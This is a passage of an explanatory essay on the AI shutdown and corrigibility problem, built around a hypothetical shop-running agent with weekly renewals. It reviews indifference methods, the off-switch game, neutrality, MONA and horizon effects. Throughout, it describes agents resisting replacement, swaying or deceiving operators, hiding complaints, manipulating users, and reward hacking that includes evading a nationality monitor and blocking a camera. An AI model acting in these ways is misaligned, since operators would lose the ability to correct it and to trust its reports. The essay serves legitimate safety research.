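2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They knew of no design that met all five.

An obvious idea is to compensate the agent with a bonus to its score if the operator replaces it. Objective B amounts to a bonus of zero. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being kept and can raise it to 90% by spending $500. Spending the $500 gains the agent an expected 0.4 × ($33,500 − bonus), which is more than $500 whenever the bonus is below $32,250.

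A $40,000 bonus creates the opposite problem, because the agent now does better if it loses the job. Soares and colleagues prove that a payoff for shutdown can be too low or too high. They consider a payoff that is too high potentially very dangerous, since an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might do deliberate harm to make people press it. A shop agent, for example, could insult customers to get itself shut down.

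Bonuses close to $33,500 are safe, but the safe range shrinks as the cost of influencing the operator falls. If the agent could sway the operator for $5, perhaps with a well-placed sentence in its weekly report, the bonus would have to be within about $13 of the right figure. No fixed bonus would stay that accurate, because a good Christmas changes how much the rest of the year is worth.

### Utility indifference

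Stuart Armstrong, one of the four co-authors of *Corrigibility*, had proposed a bonus that adjusts itself in a 2010 report, and returned to such methods with a co-author in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). The technique is called *utility indifference*. The version in *Corrigibility* gives the agent a normal score N if the operator leaves the button alone. If the operator presses it, the agent gets S + f, where S is a score for shutting down properly and f is a correction:

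f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

E is the expected value, and *a* is whatever the agent does before the operator decides. The first term adds what the agent would have expected to get by staying. The second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down, so that it doesn't seek shutdown either. Every action is then worth E[N | not pressed, a], whatever the operator does. In the shop, the $500 campaign lowers that value from $33,500 to $33,000, and the improved odds of staying add nothing, so the agent doesn't try to influence the decision.

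It matters when the compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the compensation to what the agent expects once it has reached the point where a human can press the button. At that point the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it can still have a reason to avoid getting there.

Even the careful version has serious faults, which Soares and colleagues worked out themselves. Until the operator decides, the agent behaves exactly like a profit-maximiser that believes nobody will ever press the button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that the agent will therefore make long-term investments that shutdown will almost certainly cut short. The shop agent would buy the $500 software that takes 250 days to pay for itself, even if the operator were nearly sure to close the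 shop in a month.

The agent also won't prepare for its own replacement. Suppose a handover note would take an hour to write and cost the shop $5 in sales, but without it the successor would lose $1,000. An agent that plans as though it will never leave has no reason to write the note. Increasing the penalty for a bad handover doesn't help, because the correction f cancels it. In the original example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button.

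A third fault is called *managing the news*. Suppose an agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Waiting for the result has an expected score of 5. But the agent could first build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula assigns this plan a value of 10. A shop agent might similarly arrange to be replaced after any bad month, even though this wouldn't prevent bad months. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent with a correction of this type and found that it always took the gamble, even at unfavourable odds.

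Later versions fix some of these problems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews one called causal indifference, in which the agent calculates what would follow if something outside its influence set the instruction. The agent still doesn't try to affect the instruction, but it prepares for every instruction it might receive, so it would write the handover note. However, it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, which is a serious problem for an operator who decides about renewal by reading the agent's own report.

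Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes another route. The designer first gives the agent a free way to refuse any change, so that spending $500 to head one off would be pointless. The designer then scores each action as though the agent had refused, whatever it really does, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

score = Q(action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

Q is the action's expected long-run value under the original goal. The agent receives the score when it chooses the action and ignores all later scores, so it has no future reward to protect. Hudson proves that this doesn't reduce performance for goals that place no value on their own survival, and the method produced the intended behaviour in small simulated worlds. A prompt based on the idea also made language models less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. The proof doesn't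 rule out the agent blocking a change when it can do so without lowering its score. And since Q assumes that the agent keeps its job, it is hard to see why the agent would prepare for a successor.

### An agent that wants its operator to decide

Indifference treats the operator's decision as an event that the agent shouldn't care about. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat it as useful information instead. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

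Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the chance that the human allows it. The first part is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the shop agent thinks there is an 80% chance that keeping it on would be worth $6,700 to the operator, and a 20% chance that it is unknowingly doing $20,000 of damage, perhaps by driving away loyal customers. Making sure that it stays is worth $5,360 − $4,000 = $1,360 on average. If the operator knows which case is true, leaving the decision to them is worth $5,360 on average, because they will keep the agent only if it is doing good. The agent therefore gains $4,000 on average by deferring, without being paid a bonus to do so.

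Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting can still be best when the human sometimes makes mistakes. With the shop's numbers, the agent should defer to an operator who makes the wrong choice up to about 43% of the time.

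The agent tolerates less operator error as it becomes surer of itself. If it put the chance of hidden damage at 1%, it would defer only to an operator who was wrong less than about 3% of the time. An agent with no doubt would defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

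An indefinite task makes the problem worse. After six years the shop agent will have learned a lot about what its operator wants and seen the operator make many mistakes. Both would weaken its reason to defer, just when the operator is probably watching least. Keeping the agent very uncertain isn't an attractive remedy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent with too much doubt keeps handing decisions back and is too inefficient to be useful.

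As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves acknowledged, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, an agent with another source for the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. A shop agent that could read the operator's private email might do this.

A more basic difficulty is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the human, and Hudson calls building such an agent a difficult open problem. Uncertainty doesn't help if the designers get the target wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Hudson says the result can also fail when the players have only partial information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible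 Agents* (2025) offers a guarantee for an adapted game of that kind, using a small set of utilities. Its single-round version doesn't address whether any new agents the first one builds would be corrigible.

### Neutrality about how long the agent runs

Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. His condition is called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a *trajectory* is, roughly, one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. Under POST, the agent may prefer a 30-day run that earns $3,000 to a 30-day run that earns $2,500, but it has no preference between any 30-day run and any 365-day run, whatever the two earn.

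This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because an agent that did so would choose whichever run came with an extra dollar. Thornley compares it to choosing ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Thornley uses "preference" only to describe such choices, so an agent lacks a preference wherever it picks at random.

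In practice, an agent can rarely choose how long it runs, but it can make a longer or shorter run more likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as nobody would bribe an ice-cream seller to rig the wheel that picks their flavour if they liked all the flavours equally. Thornley combines this with POST to derive *neutrality*, the principle that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

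In the shop, suppose the operator is 90% likely to replace the agent on day 30, and the $500 campaign would cut that to 10%. The agent's own profit would be:

| | Runs 30 days | Runs 365 days | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision alone | $3,000 | $36,500 | $6,350 |
| Spends $500 to sway it | $2,500 | $36,000 | $32,650 |

An agent with objective B goes by the last column and spends the money. A neutral agent compares runs of the same length, finds that the campaign loses $500 in both cases, and leaves the decision alone. Even if it knows the odds, they don't affect its choice.

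Neutrality alone doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones, as with most investments. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*. If options X and Y could both lead to the same finite set of run lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

Σ u(X | length) > Σ u(Y | length)

where u is the option's expected utility given that length, and the sum covers all the lengths. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length under that option. A neutral agent leaves those probabilities out, and so behaves much like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for retirement. The designer can also weight the lengths, so that an agent in a shop that will probably close soon doesn't buy that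 software.

### What a neutral agent neglects

A person who felt certain that they couldn't affect their chance of dying might also drive very fast. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. The chance that it is shut down before it can earn another $100 is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. Honest work earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early.

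This means an operator can no longer deter misconduct by threatening to replace the agent. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it to treat stealing as bad in itself. That works for mistakes the operator discovers in time, but retraining comes too late if a shop agent sells fake phone chargers and one starts a fire.

An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may also fail to prevent accidental shutdown, for example by not paying the hosting bill or backing up its files. Thornley addresses this by defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A crash then counts as part of the same run, during which the agent gains nothing, so the agent has reason to avoid it. By this reasoning, a neutral robot that collects rubbish waits for the traffic to clear, because a car that hit it would leave it useless but wouldn't send the signal.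 The definition doesn't protect against a signal sent by mistake. If a faulty script were about to send the stop command, a neutral agent would have no reason of its own to use resources to prevent it, so the operator would have to guard against that.

Thornley's approach leaves more room for a proper handover than utility indifference does. The agent can have almost any preferences among runs of the same length, so a designer could make those preferences depend on the state in which it leaves the shop. The agent would then prefer a 30-day run that ended with a good handover note to one that ended without it. If the designer counted only the money earned before shutdown, the agent would skip the note.

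Neutral agents can also manage the news by arranging in advance to resist shutdown if things go well. In Thornley's example, an agent about to see a coin tossed first builds a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the toss goes well. He expects that most such arrangements would take too many resources to be worthwhile, and that agents that made them anyway would choose the method that used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

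The philosopher David Thorstad thinks neutrality makes an agent give up too much. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid their taxes. That person ignores that paying taxes helps keep people out of jail. A neutral agent similarly ignores that running longer often lets it do more good, and the loss can be as large as the opportunity it passes up.

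Thornley had considered a similar comparison and replied that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers the outcome they are making less likely. The agent has no such preference, so it isn't making a mistake by its own preferences. That defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is about what the operator loses. In the shop, the loss seems bearable as long as the operator decides how long the agent runs, because an operator who wants to keep the agent can do so without its help.

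### Testing neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to be neutral in small grid worlds. An agent moves around collecting coins until a fixed number of steps runs out, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. During training it goes through the same grid 32 times without remembering what it did before. The reward for each coin is

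λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number below 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, *i* is the number of the current attempt and *k* is how many lengths are available. The value of the coin is *c*, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in its first four attempts gets 0.81 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and 1.23 times for switching. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

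The researchers tested the agents on 200 grids that weren't used in training. The agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with one standard training algorithm and 0.77 with another, where 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 74% of what was available for the length they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinarily trained agents. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorising the training grids.

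They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 436 of 1,000 new prompts, it delayed shutdown and took the more valuable coin. In the other 564, it took the best coin within reach without delaying. The ordinarily trained version delayed shutdown every time. The first model therefore collected less in total, which is the loss Thorstad objects to.

The most relevant test for the shop offered the language model a chance to influence a human overseer. Doing so had the higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative was better for each run length and kept oversight in place. On 100 prompts, the ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the neutral model 47%. A separate summary of the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes the trained agents as significantly less likely to give up reward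 to influence when they shut down.

That is an improvement, but Thornley's theory predicts 0%. An agent that had only learned to flip a coin whenever shutdown came up would score about 50%, very close to the result. The evidence is weakest for the step that matters to an operator, from choosing run lengths at random to refusing to give anything up for better odds. Cullen and colleagues say they plan to test this step directly, and to try larger models and more realistic tasks.

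### Which objective a language model has

A language model gets an instruction such as "keep this shop profitable", not a formula for shop profit. The instruction doesn't specify A, B or C, and the model interprets it according to the dispositions it acquired in training. Thornley's definition of preference still applies, because it concerns only what an agent reliably chooses.

Thorstad doubts that theorems about shutdown describe agents that care what people want. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but prefers to drop it when told to. One of Thornley's earlier theorems assumes that an agent cares only about the results of interfering with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care a great deal about interfering after a human had asked it to stop.

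This is a good reason to expect the agent to obey once the order has arrived. But an agent with objective B would obey too, and the danger is in what it does during the 30 days before the order. An agent that always obeys may also have learned to hide whatever would prompt the order. Thorstad's point is enough to protect the operator only if the agent respects the operator's wishes about how they reach a decision as well as the decision itself.

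*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the shop's dilemma. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation could replace one AI system with another that scored better on average. Each model judged each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role and installing the new one when it was the replacement.

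The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. Models in the first role often cited drawbacks of switching that the scenario didn't mention, then dismissed the same drawbacks in the second role. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias. Of two models built on the same base model, the ordinary version had a rate of 76.6% and the one trained to reason had a rate of 33.2%.

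An agent with objective A would give the same answer in both roles, since which system is better doesn't depend on who recommends it. An agent with objective C would also give the same answer in both. An agent with objective B would argue for whichever system it happened to be. But the models may have been playing the part they were given, and they had nothing to spend or lose. The huge differences between models also count against any general claim that language models resemble B.

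Some models have resisted being stopped in artificial tests, though Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to support strong conclusions about catastrophic risk. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's argument that training could plausibly make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising avoiding shutdown. A model might then come to resemble C even if no one had solved the formal problem.

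An operator can at least ask for C in words, by telling the agent to give honest advice about its replacement and do nothing else to influence the decision. That advice may well include a warning that the successor would cost the shop $6,700. To check for bias, the operator could give the same figures to a second copy of the model and tell it that it is the successor. If each copy recommends itself, the operator should ignore both recommendations.

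## Whether renewal shortens how far ahead an agent plans

Suppose the operator scores each weekly agent on the cash the online shop takes in that week, minus the cash it spends. On Sunday the agent could pay $500 for phone cases that would sell for $800 the following week. Buying them would cut its score from $700 to $200, so it doesn't, and the shop misses out on $300 of profit. The sample one-week mandate can lead to the same mistake, because it sets a target of $700 of profit and doesn't count the value of unsold stock.

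To prevent this, the operator has to add a *terminal value* to the score, which is how much the situation at the end of the week is worth. Ordinary accounting already does this crudely by valuing unsold stock at what it cost. Here that would credit the agent with $500 for the cases, so buying them would neither raise nor lower its score. If the operator credits the cases at $800 instead, buying them raises the agent's score to $1,000, so it buys them.

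The agent still works for only one week, but it now takes next week's sales into account. With a better terminal value, it would also take next year's sales into account.

### How a one-week planner can match an unlimited one

The standard way to describe planning without an end date is the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here *s* is the shop's situation on Monday morning, *a* is what the agent does that week, *r* is the week's profit and *s′* is the situation on the following Monday. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which keeps the total of future profits finite for a shop that never closes. The shop's value is the highest sum the agent can achieve of this week's profit and the discounted value of the shop next Monday.

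The shop's value next Monday already includes every later week, because the same equation applies then. An agent that plans one week ahead, with V as its terminal value, therefore picks the same action as an agent that plans forever. So does an agent that plans four weeks ahead. In its fourth week it maximises r + γV, and by the equation that maximum equals V at the start of that week. That leaves a three-week plan ending in V, and the same step reduces it to two weeks and then to one.

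In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved a version of this for training. An agent that learns only from the reward for its next step can still end up with the best possible long-run behaviour if someone adds the exact value of everything that follows to that reward.

So a short horizon restrains an agent only through what the terminal value leaves out. Suppose the operator will close the shop for good in two weeks, and the agent is considering three actions for this Sunday. It could order the phone cases. It could email customers a misleading offer, which would bring in $200 now and lose $600 next week. Or it could hide a run of complaints that would otherwise make the operator close the shop for a week to investigate. The time spent hiding them would lose $20 in sales.

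| | This week | Next week | Worth doing if the score counts cash only | Worth doing if it also counts stock | Worth doing if it also counts all of next week's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the cases | −$500 | +$800 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the misleading offer | +$200 | −$600 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hide the complaints | −$20 | +$700 | No | No | Yes |

Counting all of next week's profit stops the misleading email but gives the agent a reason to deceive its operator. The operator would do better to list what counts toward the terminal value, including stock and customer goodwill but not the profit from avoiding an investigation. Estimating the terminal value from past sales records would be easier, but the estimate would include anything that predicts later profit, and an operator who asks few questions might be one of the better predictors.

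*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead, with no terminal value. It never invests in new capabilities that would take more than N steps to become useful, so its overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future also have no immediate effect on safety. An operator who adds a terminal value loses some of both advantages with each distant consequence it includes.

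### Counting on the next renewal

An agent can also look past the end of its term because it cares about the terms that may follow. Suppose the operator renews it each week with probability *p*. It is certain of its current term, has a chance *p* of a second, *p²* of a third, and so on. The expected number of terms is

1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

An agent whose weekly term is renewed 95% of the time can expect to run for 20 weeks. At 99%, it can expect to run for 100 weeks, or nearly two years. If the agent cares about the profit from all its terms, it has an expected $14,000 at stake in the first case and $70,000 in the second. The renewal rate then acts as the discount factor γ in the Bellman equation, so an operator who nearly always renews gives the agent a long horizon even though each term lasts only a week.

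Making a single renewal certain is worth $700 to this agent at either rate (5% of $14,000, or 1% of $70,000). The agent would gain much more by permanently raising the rate from 95% to 96%, perhaps by teaching the operator to expect cheerful reports. It could then expect five more weeks of work and $3,500 more profit.

None of this applies to an agent that aims only to serve the current mandate well, but starting a fresh copy each week doesn't guarantee that the agent will have that aim.

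*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) predicts demand for far-sighted agents because people have long-term objectives, such as running factories. It also suggests that these agents are more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, while short-sighted agents are more likely to give it up once they have finished using it.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues for designing in that stake in the future. Su models an agent whose effort the operator can't see, and whose memory, record and continued identity raise its discount factor, δ. Resetting or replacing the agent reduces δ to zero. Suppose a careful week is worth 80 points to the agent and a careless one 100, and the operator ends the relationship after any careless week. Working carefully indefinitely is worth 80/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good for the agent as being careless once δ reaches 0.2. An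 agent with no future would choose the careless week. In Su's model, an operator who checks less can make up for it by committing to a longer relationship.

An agent that stands to lose more from a careless week also has a stronger reason to hide one. Su accepts that a design like this must limit both self-preservation and the gaming of performance measures. It is also unclear how much language models respond to such stakes. In Su's 240 runs with two models, persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. Su tested the effect of continued identity only in a simulation, where the agents were built to respond to incentives.

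### Selecting agents that get renewed

An agent can become good at getting renewed without planning for it. Suppose a company starts 50 shop agents that report bad news candidly and 50 that play it down. Each week, operators renew 90% of the candid agents and 98% of the others. After 26 weeks, about 3 candid agents and 30 of the others are still running. If the company then copies the survivors' prompts or trains new models on their work, playing down bad news will spread, even though every agent considered only the current week.

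*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment in which selection undid agents' short-sightedness. The agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost an agent half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next step. The training gave no weight to later rewards, so the agents should have defected, and nearly all did with the basic training method.

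The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents now often cooperated, giving up points today for points tomorrow. Larger groups and more frequent replacement both increased cooperation. An operator who runs many shops and copies the most profitable agent's notes to the others every Monday would be doing something similar. Weekly terms would give that selection more chances to work than yearly ones.

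Even without copying, Q-learning, a common algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its agents tended to repeat their actions, so an agent that cooperated had usually cooperated on the previous step too. When good results accompanied its cooperation, the agent credited them to its current action.

The remedy was to rotate the agents among copies of the environment, so that the next agent collected the benefit of each investment. This brought cooperation down to near the level of basic training in most cases, although it still reached 20% with ten agents and replacement at every step. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection had made predictions more accurate, partly by changing which users stayed and what they liked.

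Agents can also learn to plan far ahead from the measure used to select them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a recommender that picks one video at a time but is scored on how long people watch in a session. It learns which videos lead to more viewing later. For a system that developers retrain repeatedly, the paper suggests treating the longest horizon among the measures used to score it as the system's real horizon. A shop's operator might sensibly check for slow changes by comparing profit with last year's. If renewal depends partly on that comparison, training agents to win renewals would teach them to look about a year ahead.

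Renewal also depends on the reviewer's opinion, which an agent can improve without improving the shop. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A shop agent trained on renewals might similarly write flattering reports only for operators who don't check them, so a test with a careful operator wouldn't reveal the problem.

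Shortening the training horizon doesn't stop an agent from learning to please a reviewer instead of doing the job well, because it can please a reviewer in one step. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model learned from scores another model gave its replies. The scores kept rising, but results on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. This happened whether training covered one reply or a whole conversation, and the model used some of the same tricks in both, such as asking several questions in one reply.

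Competition can also make agents more deceptive. *Evolving Deception* (2026) let agents revise their strategies after winning or losing. In a version that neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while a measure of how much it deceived rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The extra wins could have had another cause, but the researchers attribute them to more effective deception.

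*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models the general case. If real ability and fooling evaluators both help a system get selected, selection increases both. Judging systems by criteria that don't depend on human opinion could remove the pressure to fool people, though agents could still game the criteria. This is another reason to take the profit figure from the bank statement, although that figure doesn't show whether the agent misled customers to earn the money.

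### Letting the overseer supply the foresight

The main answer to these problems is for the agent to learn only from the near-term results of its actions, while a person judges their long-term effects. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described the trade-off early on. A user who can't do a backflip could still teach a short-sighted agent to do one by rewarding each movement. But the user would have to work out which movements helped, and would be responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences.

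The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), turns this into a training procedure for agents. It targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want, using several steps that only work together. For each action, the agent learns from

r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training goes as follows:

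1. The agent carries out the whole task.
2. The overseer rates each action on how useful it looks, without using what actually came of it.
3. The trainer cuts the run into single steps and gives each its own reward plus its approval.
4. The trainer updates the model as if each step had been a complete task.

The approval is a terminal value that a person supplies. A MONA agent can act on a long plan only if each step looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent gains nothing in training from influencing later states or rewards. It still gains from influencing the approval for its current step, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

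The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its score was high, but its code did badly on good tests it hadn't written. The MONA version scored lower in training but wrote better code.

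In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to pass nationality to itself through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

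The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers varied how far ahead the agent planned. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent that planned one step ahead pushed in one box, and planning further ahead made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. An overseer with poor foresight may therefore be tempted to let the agent plan further ahead.

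### What the overseer must not look at

The results depend on how the overseer judges each step. In a variation on the loan task, the overseer based its approval of each rewritten application on how well a fixed copy of the model scored when it made the loan decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led that copy to use nationality, so the hack came back even though the agent still learned from one step at a time.

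When an agent runs a shop, the operator has to judge whether each decision looks sensible at the time the agent makes it. If the operator tried to improve the reviews by waiting a quarter and approving the decisions that had made money, the agent would learn whatever makes money over a quarter, including tricks the operator never noticed. Consulting a better forecaster helps with foresight but brings back some of the risk, since the forecaster may predict that a trick will work and recommend it without explaining why.

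MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A week of running a shop is probably too large a step. An agent could delete complaints on Tuesday and benefit from a clean record on Sunday, within a single term.

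The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer to some extent. When the overseer's approval accurately reflects how things would go if an expert took over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

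In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused a disaster. That advice looks less safe now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, finds that hacking has become more sophisticated as models have become more capable, progressing to coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence on whether more capable models hack more often is mixed.

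The practical obstacle is finding an overseer. In the grid experiments, approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with small models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

| | Hacked the reward | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
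| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. The third is Heath's pilot, and its zero isn't very reassuring, because an agent that can barely push one box is unlikely to manage a trick that requires two. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. More training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

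### Short-sighted in fact as well as in name

A weekly end date does very little to shorten how far ahead an agent plans if its score, its training or its own aims depend on what happens after the week ends. To make the agent plan only to the end of the week, the operator would list what it gets credit for leaving behind, such as stock, finished orders and satisfied customers, and exclude its own renewal from that list. The developer would not train the model to win renewals, and nobody would choose which agents to copy by how long they had lasted. Reviewers would judge each decision separately, before knowing how it turned out.

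An operator who rents a model can't control how its developer trained it, but can test for some of the effects. For example, the operator can start two copies on a Sunday with the same notes and the same credits for stock, then tell one that another company's model will take over on Monday and the other that its own renewal is almost certain. If only the second copy plays down the complaints in its report, it is probably planning for a term that nobody has given it. If both write the same honest report, that is weaker evidence, because a model may recognise a test or flatter every operator.

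## What finite training teaches an agent deployed without an end date

A developer can train an agent to run an online shop using 90 days of trading or a year of it, but eventually has to stop, add up the profits and release the model. If the shop then stays open for six years, most of that time will fall after the point where even the longest scored run ended. How the agent behaves in those later years depends on what it learned from the shorter runs, and several very different lessons could have earned it the same score.

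*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, points out that if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no adjustment to the model can reflect what happened more than six months after an action. Training therefore can't have directly punished the model for ignoring later consequences. A developer who keeps training on records from working shops can extend this limit, but never beyond the age of the oldest shop.

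The time horizon an agent learns can also be longer than it looks. A developer may score behaviour in short stretches called *episodes*, but selection among agents can still favour those that act to improve results after an episode ends, as it did in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. If a company tried out shop agents for twelve weeks and kept the one with the best final week, it would favour agents that accept worse results in early weeks to do well in the last.

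### Scoring a task that never ends

Researchers distinguish *episodic* tasks, such as games of chess, from *continuing* tasks, which have no natural breaks. In an episodic task, the trainer can add up the rewards. That doesn't work for a continuing task, because a shop that makes $1 a day forever and a shop that makes $100 a day forever both earn an infinite amount.

One solution is to discount later rewards:

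G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first day's profit, R₂ the second day's, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, as in the Bellman equation. Another solution is to use the average profit per day over a longer and longer period:

r(π) = lim (T → ∞) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] / T

The symbol π stands for the agent's *policy*, its way of choosing actions, and T is the number of days. *Chapter 13 Average Reward in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that discounting became the more common choice partly because the field focused on games and other tasks with clear endings.

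The two measures can disagree. Compare an agent that makes a steady $100 a day with one that squeezes its customers, making $150 a day for 30 days and $80 a day after they start to leave:

| Measure | Steady agent | Squeezing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | $1,000 | $1,470 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | $10,000 | $9,822 |
| Long-run average per day | $100 | $80 |

The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, argues against discounting for continuing tasks. *Sutton & Barto summary chap 10* (2019) lists a section titled "Deprecating the Discounted Setting". A neural network can't learn a separate best response to every situation, so the trainer needs one figure for the whole policy. An obvious choice is the discounted total reward, averaged over all the days the policy meets in the long run. This equals r(π)/(1 − γ), where r(π) is the policy's average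 reward per day and γ is the discount factor. Changing γ scales every policy's figure by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking, so the trainer might as well use the average reward.

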